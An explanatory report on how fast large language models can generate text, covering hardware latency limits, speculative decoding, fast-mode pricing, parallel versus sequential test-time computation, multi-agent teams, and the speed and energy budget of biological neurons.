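The answer comes fastest with 26 GPUs, and adding more slows it down. Near the best number of GPUs for a large model, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20 per cent, while halving the delay between GPUs shortens it by 37 per cent. Because of this delay, the number of layers affects speed more than their width does. Doubling the number of layers doubles the minimum time, while doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters but adds only about 60 per cent to the time. Some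 models, including Google's PaLM, compute two parts of each layer in parallel, which can halve the number of times the GPUs wait for each other, but developers have to choose this design before training.

Larger models usually have more and wider layers. Erdil's rule of thumb is that the top speed of a dense model falls with the square root of its size. Google researchers published measurements in 2022 that fit this well. Their best times per token were 4, 13 and 32 ms for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

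Erdil's fuller model adds the fixed time that current software takes to start each operation, about 4 µs for a multiplication and 6.8 µs for an exchange between GPUs. Over 320 multiplications, these delays add up to 3.5 ms per token, so Llama 3 70B could not exceed about 290 tokens per second on any number of these GPUs. With one byte per parameter, the fuller model gives a maximum of 152 tokens per second on H100s. The maximum on V100s, which are two generations older, is 105, although the H100 has nearly four times the memory bandwidth.

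In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia calculate what better hardware could achieve. They assume chips resembling Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, exchanges among 128 chips that take 1.5 µs, and no software delays. Under these assumptions, 128 chips running Llama 3.1 405B could write one answer at 776 tokens per second, or serve about 12,000 users at 28 tokens per second each, for a total of 337,000 tokens per second. Erdil's maximum for this model on H100s is only 122 tokens per second, even with the drafting method described below, mainly because he allows for much longer delays.

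Even in this optimistic calculation, chips serving a single stream spend over 40 per cent of the time waiting for one another. Davies and colleagues find that faster memory could raise the speed to between 1,500 and 2,800 tokens per second with long texts. They conclude that reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter texts or methods that generate more tokens in parallel.

### Drafting with a smaller model

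Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens per pass without changing the answers it tends to give. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens one at a time. The large model then checks the whole draft in one pass, which is possible because the drafted tokens are all available at once, like the tokens of a user's question. The chip reads the large model's weights once for the whole draft, and the checking uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle.

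The check compares the large model's probability for each drafted token, *p*, with the small model's, *q*. If *p* is at least as high as *q*, the program keeps the token. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small model did.

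Suppose the large model gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The small model drafts "cat" 80 per cent of the time, and the program keeps it in three-quarters of those cases, so "cat" appears 60 per cent of the time. The small model drafts "dog" the other 20 per cent of the time, and the program always keeps it. The program replaces the rejected "cat" drafts, which make up another 20 per cent of all cases, with "dog". The result is 60 per cent "cat" and 40 per cent "dog", the same as the large model would produce alone.

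If the program accepts each token with probability *a* and each draft has *k* tokens, Erdil's formula for the average number of tokens per round is

(1 − *aᵏ*)/(1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, the average is 3.4 tokens per round. If a pass takes 10 ms for the large model and 1 ms for the small one, a round takes 15 ms, or about 4.5 ms per token instead of 10 ms. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because the average cannot exceed 5 tokens per round at this acceptance rate and the small model still has to write its draft one token at a time.

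Erdil tested pairs of Llama models and found acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9. His model predicts that, at a rate of 0.8, drafting raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by about 12 per cent. The gain is smaller when a large batch already keeps the arithmetic units busy, because checking drafts then competes with other streams for those units.

Other ways to speed up writing change the model itself. Storing weights in half as many bits reduces the time per token by about 20 per cent in Erdil's model, but can change the answers. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern proposes much larger changes, such as merging layers, shrinking the model and wiring its weights permanently into a chip. Gwern guesses that a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on very fast hardware could then take about 10 ms. The essay includes no test of these changes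 combined, and a model altered this much might write worse programs.

### Memory on the chip

Some manufacturers avoid slow reads from main memory by keeping the weights in SRAM, the fast memory on the chip itself. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that other manufacturers cut into many chips. Groq, which is unrelated to xAI's Grok models, uses many small chips.

This approach limits how much memory each chip has. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* gives Nvidia's figures for the Groq 3 chip, which holds 500 MB and reads 150 TB per second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU holds 288 GB and reads 22 TB per second. The Groq chip can therefore read its entire memory in 3.3 µs, while the GPU needs 13 ms. But a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need 2,000 Groq chips, or about eight of Nvidia's racks, compared with four GPUs.

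Nvidia sells Groq's design under an agreement from December 2025. w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) describes it as a non-exclusive licence, under which Groq's founder and other staff also moved to Nvidia. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia’s Groq tie-in* calls it an acquisition of assets. It also reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, explained the deal by saying that GPUs run out of memory bandwidth above about 1,000 tokens per second.

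Davies and colleagues' calculations support using both kinds of chip. Designs that rely on SRAM give the highest speeds. But when users accept low speeds, these designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective than chips with large main memories, because they have too little room for the caches of a large batch.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

The best independent comparison comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which timed Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, at several providers. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports the results. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* gives speeds for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, measured with OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI services.

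OpenAI has published figures for two services on Cerebras hardware. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presents a small model for programmers, and *Previewing Ultrafast* presents a faster service for the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol 14 times faster* says that Ultrafast runs the existing model at 14 times the speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second.

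| Model and service | Tokens per second per stream | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, median provider | about 43 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6, fastest provider using GPUs | about 146 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | about 40 | SemiAnalysis and OpenRouter |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode | over 100, later about 70 | SemiAnalysis and OpenRouter |
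| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | implied by the vendor's figures |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | vendor |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | vendor |

These large models therefore ordinarily generate around 40 to 55 tokens per second, and the fastest service is about twenty times as fast. The Kimi figures are the strongest evidence that hardware and batching account for much of this range, because the model is the same in all three rows. Most of the vendors' figures are maximums, and the drop in Claude's fast mode shows that a speed at launch may not last.

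### What buyers pay for

Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell a fast mode for some of their models. Anthropic's *Fast mode* promises up to 2.5 times the standard output speed from the same model, but says the gain is mainly in how fast the model generates text, not in the wait for the first token. Neither company explains how it achieves the speed, though smaller batches would be an obvious way.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that fast mode for Opus 4.6 launched at $150 per million tokens written, six times the standard $25. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Fast mode* guide for its programming tool Claude Code listed $40 for the newer Opus 5.5 and $80 for Fable 5.2.

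OpenAI's prices show the trade-off more completely. CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing* lists them for GPT-6 Astra, per million tokens:

| Service | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Batch or Flex, for work that can wait | $5 | $25 |
| Standard | $10 | $50 |
| Fast mode, up to 2.5 times standard speed | $20 | $100 |

Customers therefore pay four times as much for fast answers as for slow ones from the same model. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also guarantees more than 80 tokens per second 99 per cent of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol, so part of the higher price pays for a steady speed at busy hours.

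Erdil estimates the value of speed from the services that companies offered in 2024. He assumes that a token's value to a typical buyer rises as a power of speed, and that providers choose the speed that gives the buyer the most value for money. A power of about 3 fits the market best. At that power, a token that arrives 2.5 times as fast would be worth almost 16 times as much, far more than any of these premiums. Paying double for that speed is worthwhile if the power is above 0.76, and paying six times as much is worthwhile if it is above about 2.

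Half-price slow service sells alongside fast mode, so buyers evidently differ in how much they value speed. The same buyer may also want speed for one task and volume for another. Prices depend on what customers will pay as well as what a service costs to run. SemiAnalysis believes fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product per sale.

Speed matters most when a person is waiting. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid iteration on code, and standard speed for long tasks the model does alone. Some programmers give up quality for speed. SemiAnalysis says its staff, for the first time, chose a weaker model because it was faster, and paid extra for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) tested the fast model Codex-Spark by having it draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The regular model drew a much better pelican, but he found that the fast one let him work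 without losing his concentration.

Chip makers expect demand for speed to come mainly from programs. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Nvidia's view that 100 tokens per second may be enough for people but is very slow for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps and exchange messages with one another. Nvidia is aiming for up to 1,500 tokens per second. This is a sales argument, and it conflicts with Anthropic's advice to use standard speed for long independent tasks.

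The benefit to an agent also depends on how much of its time it spends writing. OpenAI estimates the length of a programming task as the total time spent writing, reading, running tools and sending data over the network. If writing takes up 60 seconds of a 100-second task, writing 14 times as fast reduces the total to about 44 seconds. Amdahl's law applies again, because the tools and the network don't speed up. When OpenAI introduced Codex-Spark, it also cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and its servers by 80 per cent.

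The speed of each answer matters less when a buyer has many separate questions. tbreak's *OpenAI Ultrafast mode GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a test by Cerebras in which GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic problems, in 11 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, an average of 113 seconds per question compared with 16 for Sol. But no question depends on the answer to another, so a buyer whose usage limits allowed it could send all 2,500 to the slower service at once and wait only as long as the longest answer takes.

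## Experiments: longer reasoning against more attempts

A model can work through a hard question in one long chain of reasoning, or attempt it many times in parallel. Twenty attempts of 1,000 tokens each take roughly as much computation as one chain of 20,000 tokens. At 50 tokens per second, the attempts take 20 seconds if they all run at once, while the chain takes 400 seconds. The chain is worth the wait only if it gives a better answer. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by giving both methods the same amount of test-time computation, the computation a model uses to answer rather than to learn.

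### Voting, checking and revising

Suppose a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time. The chance that twenty independent attempts all fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 per cent. If the user has a reliable way to check answers, such as a set of tests for a computer program, running twenty attempts in parallel raises the success rate from 10 to 88 per cent in the time of one attempt.

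This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of the others. But a model could also score 10 per cent on a set of problems by always solving the same tenth of them and never solving the rest, in which case repeated attempts would not raise its score.

Without a checker, a program can take the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of 21 independent attempts is right 83 per cent of the time, but this falls to 17 per cent if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time. Voting favours the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct. On the problem that the model solves one time in ten, voting therefore works only if the wrong answers are so varied that each is less common than the right one. The program can instead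 ask a model to read all the candidates and choose one, but this uses extra tokens and the model can choose badly.

Revision spends the budget in sequence. The model criticises its first answer and then writes a new one, which helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, express this as a formula. If a share *p* of first answers is right, and revision repairs a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *d* of the right ones, the change in accuracy is

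(1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*

A model that corrects 20 per cent of its wrong answers and spoils 5 per cent of its right ones gains 5 percentage points if it starts at 60 per cent accuracy. It gains nothing if it starts at 80 per cent, and loses 2.5 points if it starts at 90 per cent, because fewer of its answers were wrong to begin with.

### Equal budgets, different winners

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared parallel and sequential methods on mathematics problems. They found that a small model with more test-time computation could match a larger one on problems the small model already solved some of the time. Later studies have had conflicting results on whether parallel or sequential methods are better.

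In *The Sequential Edge* (2025), repeatedly refining one answer beat majority voting among separate attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every token budget tested. The researchers used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, in a version that normally answers without long reasoning. They set budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question and forced the model to use the full amount.

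*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reaches the opposite result with three small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to reason on the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The models worked on mathematical problems ranging from school exercises to the AIME, an American competition. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, parallel attempts were about 22 per cent more accurate than a single chain that the researchers extended by prompting the model to wait and think more, and about 47 per cent more accurate than a chain of fixed length. Extending the chain sometimes made the answers worse. Yang and colleagues cite another study in which a long chain eventually fell behind parallel attempts at the same budget.

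How much the models usually reason may explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen model reasons little at first, so extending its reasoning can catch mistakes. The smaller models already reason at length, and the extra prompt takes effect only where their reasoning would have ended. The two studies also use different tasks and different methods of extending the chain of reasoning, so they do not show that science questions depend more on sequential reasoning than mathematics does.

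### Errors in long chains

The case for sequential computation is stronger when a task clearly consists of many steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests how well models carry out a long task turn by turn. At each turn, the researchers either let Google's Gemma 3 12B write out its reasoning or had it give several quick answers and took a majority vote. Both methods used the same number of tokens on average. Voting was only slightly better than a single quick answer and much worse than written reasoning.

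A simple calculation shows why this result is surprising. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single error ruins the outcome. It completes 100 steps 37 per cent of the time, but 1,000 steps only about four times in 100,000. Even if it attempted all 1,000 steps twenty times, every attempt would almost always fail. If its errors were independent, voting among three attempts at every step would make each step 99.97 per cent reliable, and the model would complete 1,000 steps 74 per cent of the time. Voting in the experiment had no such effect. Either the quick answers tended to share the same mistakes, or a single turn already needed more steps than the model could perform without writing them down.

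The number of steps that must happen in order depends on the task and the method, but the error rate at each step depends on the model. A model that makes one error in 10,000 steps would complete 1,000 steps without an error about 90 per cent of the time. Failures in long chains are therefore weak evidence against using long chains, because a later model may make fewer errors or notice more of them.

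The same caution applies to reports that thinking longer makes answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) looked for such cases and had to use tasks designed specially to find them. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as the reasoning grew longer. The paper counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2 per cent and the ranges of uncertainty didn't overlap. The effect is therefore real on the specially designed tasks, but tasks chosen for this purpose cannot show how common it is.

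Training can remove the harm from longer reasoning in at least some models. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studies models that answer questions about sound. Before training, accuracy collapsed when the model reasoned for longer, and ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, made accuracy erratic. When the researchers also rewarded good reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5 per cent. The task had not changed, so the earlier harm came from the model. But the best version, which also learned to avoid unnecessary thinking, reached 77.1 per cent with chains of only 35 to 40 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about chains of many thousands of tokens.

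### Finding the right answer among several

Yang and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2026, testing five cheap reasoning models on 60 mathematical problems, 100 programming problems, 160 office tasks in simulated apps, and 30 command-line tasks. A single answer to a mathematical or programming problem could use up to 131,072 tokens, so the baseline already allowed a long chain of reasoning.

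They compared this single answer with three methods. The method with the smallest budget produced two answers and chose between them by a simple rule. With up to four times the original budget, a model could either write three answers and judge them itself, or criticise its one answer and revise it. On the app and command-line tasks, actions had lasting effects, so a model could not make several complete attempts and keep the best. Instead, it compared plans and carried out one. For the revision method on these tasks, it reviewed its work after every two steps. The table shows the average change from a single answer in percentage points. Only two of the models ran the revision method, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others.

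| Tasks | Two candidates, simple rule | Several candidates, model as judge | Criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.7 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Programming | +6.2 | −8.6 | −0.5 |
| Tasks in apps | −4.2 | −4.6 | −7.2 |
| Command line | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |

The large loss in programming came mostly from the judge. Each problem included a few sample inputs with the correct outputs, and the simple rule kept the program that passed the most samples. The judge read three programs and could also run the samples, but it often failed to return a usable choice. For the model GLM-5, at least one of the three programs was correct on 88 of the 100 problems, but the judge submitted a correct one on only 55.

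Yang and colleagues then applied other selection rules to the same saved programs. Across all five models, at least one candidate was correct in 457 of 500 cases, and the judge had submitted a correct program in 376. Keeping the first available program whenever the judge failed to choose raised this to 437, and choosing by the sample tests raised it to 453. Because programs are easy to test, the sample tests captured nearly all the benefit of the extra attempts without a judge.

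Mathematics had no such test, and the choice of method mattered less. Yang and colleagues had 292 saved sets of answers, each from one model on one problem. The judge with the same fallback chose a right answer from 186 of these sets and majority voting from 182, a difference that could be due to chance. One model, Qwen3-Next, produced at least one right answer on 38 problems but submitted one on only 30, because it chose a wrong answer on the other eight.

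This experiment does not settle whether parallel attempts beat revision at equal cost, because the two methods had the same maximum budget but spent different amounts. On mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 problems with parallel attempts and a judge, at 18 cents per problem, and 48 with revision, at 10 cents. It solved 46 with a single answer. Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with a single answer, also at 10 cents per problem. At those prices, a buyer would have done better to pay for the stronger model than for more attempts by the weaker one.

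The results on the app tasks are better evidence about the models than about planning. MiniMax M2.5 failed at some stage of the planning process on 159 of 160 tasks, so it almost never carried out a plan properly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the clearest loss, completing 78 tasks alone but only 55 when it reviewed its work every two steps.

### Teams of agents

Multiple attempts at the same problem repeat one another's work, whereas a team of agents can divide a task, with each agent using tools such as web search for its own part. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, covering 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents.

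They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with direct exchanges between agents. The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the range of relative changes across the four kinds of team.

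| Tasks | One agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command line | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Records of the runs suggest why financial analysis and planning were at opposite ends of the results. To assess a company, one agent could read the news while another read official filings and a third studied the effects on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings, and the success rate rose to 63.1 per cent. To make an object in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. When a coordinator divided this work, it assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, but only the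 third agent's work was necessary, because looking up a recipe took a single step and every agent could already see the inventory.

Teams gain nothing on these tasks because the tasks are sequential, but that does not explain why the success rate falls by 39 to 70 per cent. A good coordinator would give such a task to one agent and do about as well as that agent alone, so the size of the loss measures how badly these models divided the work.

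Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks for complexity, partly by how much its steps depend on one another. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and planning 0.42, so the measure does not separate the two. Their explanation that financial analysis can be divided and planning cannot comes from reading the records. It is plausible, but a stronger test would rate how well tasks divide before any team attempts them.

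The token budgets are also unclear. Kim and colleagues say that they gave every system the same total number of tokens, 4,800 per trial on average. But they also report that a single agent and a team with a coordinator both succeeded about 46 per cent of the time, and that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. That would mean the team used about three times as many tokens. If the teams did use more, some of their gain in financial analysis may come from extra computation, and their loss in planning counts even more heavily against them. If the budgets were equal, each agent in a team had very few tokens, and a team with a larger budget might do better.

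Kim and colleagues also propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. But on the office tasks, where a single agent reached 62.9 per cent, debating agents reached 66.4. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker when the analysis accounts for there being only six sets of tasks. A single agent did almost as well at fixing software as at planning, yet teams lost far less on software, so high single-agent success alone cannot explain the losses in planning.

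Larger teams spend more effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. From the teams they measured, they estimate that six agents would need about 69 turns in total and ten agents 157, compared with seven for one agent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that when agents built web applications, token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, though the team's total kept rising with its size. These token counts don't show how soon each team finished or how well its application worked.

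### Training a model to divide work

Current models also divide a token budget poorly when they work alone. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes an exam in which a model had one token budget for several questions, each worth a different number of points. The models mostly worked through the questions in order and used too many tokens on the early ones, regardless of their value. When asked to plan first, they spread the tokens more evenly but still did not favor the questions worth the most points.

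Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, has trained a model to divide work. It calls the result an agent swarm. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines this as a team in which one coordinating model creates sub-agents during the task, gives them different roles and tools, runs many of them at once and combines their results. According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company trained only the coordinator and left the sub-agents unchanged. This avoided the problem of working out which of many agents to correct when a task failed.

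Rewarding only the final result caused what the report calls serial collapse, in which the coordinator stopped creating sub-agents and did everything itself. Moonshot added a reward for creating them, but this alone would have encouraged the coordinator to start many pointless ones, so Moonshot also rewarded sub-agents for finishing their jobs. It gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero, so that by the end of training only success at the task counted.

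To measure time, Moonshot counts what it calls critical steps, which are an agent's version of serial depth. The work proceeds in stages. Each stage counts the coordinator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent in that stage:

critical steps = sum over stages of (coordinator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose a coordinator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps, and one more step to combine their results. The total work is 54 steps, but there are only 32 critical steps. If the coordinator splits the longest job into two independent halves of 15 steps, the total stays at 54 and the critical steps fall to 17. Ten more sub-agents with five steps each would add 50 steps of work without changing the critical steps. Kimi writes in a summary of the method that more subtasks help only if they shorten the critical path. The count treats all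 steps as equally long, so it only approximates time when one step reads a short message and another runs a large program.

Moonshot tested the swarm on WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts from the web. The swarm finished up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent and scored 79.0 per cent against 72.8, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the *Kimi K2.5* model card lists 60.6 per cent for a single agent and 78.4 for the swarm. But a single agent with a better way of managing its accumulated text reached 74.9, so most of the improvement did not require a swarm.

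These are the company's own figures, and they do not show that the swarm used the same amount of computation as the single agent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls Moonshot's method the clearest published example of its kind, but adds that the company has released too little detail for others to reproduce it. Moonshot also chose tasks that suit the swarm, which Kimi describes as excelling where work can run in parallel.

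Even on these tasks, the longest chain limits the gain. The K2.5 swarm could use up to 100 sub-agents. According to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the K2.6 version can use up to 300, but it still reduces the critical steps in large searches by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

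## Measured speed and energy use of neurons

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but only a small fraction are firing at any moment. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can fire a hundred times a second but on average fires a few times a second or less. Much of this difference is due to the brain's limited energy supply.

### Firing rates and delays

Physiologists count spikes with fine electrodes placed in or beside a neuron. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* reports that single neurons in moving rats fired between 0.15 and 16 times a second, with averages of 1.5 to 4 in different studies. The true averages are probably lower, because electrodes detect active neurons more easily than quiet ones. Neurons that take part in a task fire much faster, and briefly reached 100 spikes a second in monkey recordings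 cited by Lennie (2003) in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*. Some types of neuron can fire several hundred times a second in short bursts.

The table gives typical textbook values for the other delays.

| Quantity | Typical range | How physiologists measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after a spike | about 1 ms in which no new spike can start, then several ms in which it takes a stronger input | two electrical pulses in quick succession |
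| Delay at a chemical synapse | about 0.5 to 1 ms | electrodes on both sides of the synapse |
| Speed in thin, uninsulated fibres | about 0.2 to 2 metres per second | time between two points on the fibre |
| Speed in insulated fibres | a few metres per second to about 100 | the same |
| Travel between the two halves of the brain | roughly 10 to 30 ms | a pulse on one side and an electrode on the other |

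The insulation is a fatty layer called myelin. The fastest fibres run to the muscles and from the sense organs, while most insulated fibres inside the brain are thinner and slower. A spike travels 10 centimetres in 20 milliseconds (ms) at 5 metres per second, but takes about 330 ms in an uninsulated fibre at 0.3 metres per second. *Making BREAD* notes that most of the brain's connections are between nearby neurons, yet any two neurons are only a few connections apart.

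A receiving neuron also takes time, often several milliseconds, to collect enough input to fire. The time from a spike in one cell to a spike in its neighbour is therefore perhaps 3 to 10 ms, much longer than the delay at the synapse alone.

A neuron can time its spikes much more precisely than its average firing rate suggests. A cell that fires once a second may still fire within a millisecond or two of a particular event. Hearing is more precise still. People can tell which side a sound comes from when it reaches one ear only about 10 millionths of a second before the other, because the brain compares the timing of spikes from many cells. However, a low rate limits how often a neuron can signal, and each link in a long chain of neurons adds a delay of several milliseconds.

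### The brain's energy budget

The brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, according to *Information thermodynamics* (2024). This is about a fifth of what an adult's body uses at rest, although the brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body's weight. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025) describes a review by Jamadar's laboratory of brain scans that tracked glucose consumption and blood flow. In the review, a brain working on a task used only about 5 per cent more energy than a resting one.

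Lennie used this nearly fixed supply to estimate how often human neurons can fire. Cells get energy from a molecule called ATP, and measurements of glucose consumption imply that the cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ of these molecules a minute. About half of them drive pumps that push sodium out of cells and bring potassium back in. Most of that half maintains the resting voltage of cells, leaving about 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules a minute for spikes. The pumps need 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules to undo the effects of one spike, and the cortex has about 19 billion neurons. The supply therefore allows an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one spike every six seconds.

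If a strong signal is 10 spikes within 200 ms, or 50 a second, then an average of 0.16 spikes a second per neuron allows only 0.16/50 of the neurons, or 1 in 312, to send one at the same time, and the rest must be silent. When Lennie chose every uncertain value to lower the energy used per spike, the average rose to 0.94 a second, which would allow about 1 in 53. In the best estimate, an average of 13 spikes a second throughout the cortex would use more energy than the whole body normally does.

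The limit applies to the cortex as a whole, and a busy region can use more than its share of the energy. Glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a rich, flickering scene. Lennie calculates that this increase would let between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25 neurons there fire at 50 spikes a second, depending on how active they were beforehand.

The figure for energy per spike in this estimate builds on *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, in which Attwell and Laughlin (2001) added up the energy used by each process in the rat cortex. At 4 spikes a second per neuron, spikes took 47 per cent of the energy for signalling, and their effects on receiving neurons took 34 per cent. Total energy use, with an allowance for basic upkeep, was 40 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, within the range of 33 to 50 measured in rats.

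Attwell and Laughlin also asked which pattern of activity would use the least energy. For example, a group of neurons that has to represent 100 different situations, one at a time, needs 100 neurons if a single active neuron represents each situation. If a pair of active neurons represents each situation, 15 neurons are enough, because they form 105 different pairs. If every neuron uses one unit of energy at rest and an active neuron uses one more for signalling, the first code uses 101 units and the second 17. A code with three active neurons out of 10 uses 13. At 4 spikes a second, signalling takes 6.4 times as much energy as resting, and the pair then uses less than the group of three, at 27.8 units against 29.2. From calculations of this kind they predict that at most about 15 per cent of neurons should be active together. This is an estimate for the code that uses the least energy, whereas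 Lennie's 1 in 312 is the most activity that the energy supply can support.

Later work found that spikes use less energy than the 2001 budget assumed. Attwell and Laughlin had multiplied the theoretical minimum of sodium by four, a factor that, according to *Synapses*, came from the giant nerve fibre of the squid. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* cites measurements of sodium entry only 25 per cent above the minimum. In a revised budget for rodents, the electrical part of a spike uses about a third of the energy originally estimated. Spikes then account for about 20 per cent of the energy used, and the effects on receiving neurons for about 50 per cent. If the same correction holds for Lennie's human neurons, the energy needed for a spike and all its effects falls by roughly a quarter, and the average rate rises to about 0.22 spikes a second, which is still very low.

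### Why slow neurons save energy

Lowering the voltage saves energy in slow circuits on a chip. A neuron can't trade speed for a lower voltage, but it can save energy by firing rarely, since a rare spike can carry more information than a common one. If a neuron fires once in a thousand milliseconds, the spike's timing to the millisecond is one of a thousand possibilities, which is about 10 bits.

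The next table shows this calculation for an ideal neuron that either fires or stays silent in each millisecond, with no noise and no recovery time. It uses Lennie's figures for the energy use of a human neuron, 2.4 × 10⁹ molecules of ATP per spike and 8.6 × 10⁸ per second at rest. Each row gives the number of neurons needed to match the information from one neuron firing 100 spikes a second, and the group's energy use relative to that neuron's.

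| Spikes per second per neuron | Most bits per second per neuron | Neurons needed | Energy of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 469 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 81 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 41 | 0.56 |
| 0.16 | 2.2 | 209 | 1.08 |

Forty-one slow neurons can replace one fast neuron and use a little over half the energy. The saving disappears at very low firing rates, because each additional neuron uses energy to maintain its resting voltage. Real neurons probably save less than ideal ones. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) cites measurements of about 2 bits per spike over a wide range of firing rates. If every spike carried 2 bits at every rate, using more and slower neurons would save no energy.

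The evidence for energy economy is better at the synapse. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes an earlier experiment on the connection that relays signals from the eye to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Larger currents in the receiving cell would have transmitted more information, but the natural currents transmitted more information per unit of energy than either larger or smaller ones. This synapse therefore gives up some capacity to save energy. The experiment covered only one type of synapse, so it doesn't establish that the whole brain follows the same rule.

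Faster fibres also use more energy and take up more space. In the circuits of the cortex, a signal's speed rises with the square root of the fibre's diameter, according to *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*. Doubling the speed therefore requires a fibre four times as thick, with sixteen times the volume. The energy for a spike in an uninsulated fibre is proportional to the fibre's surface area, so it rises fourfold. Insulating fibres with myelin increases speed for much less energy, but myelin takes up space, and insulated fibres already fill about half the human brain.

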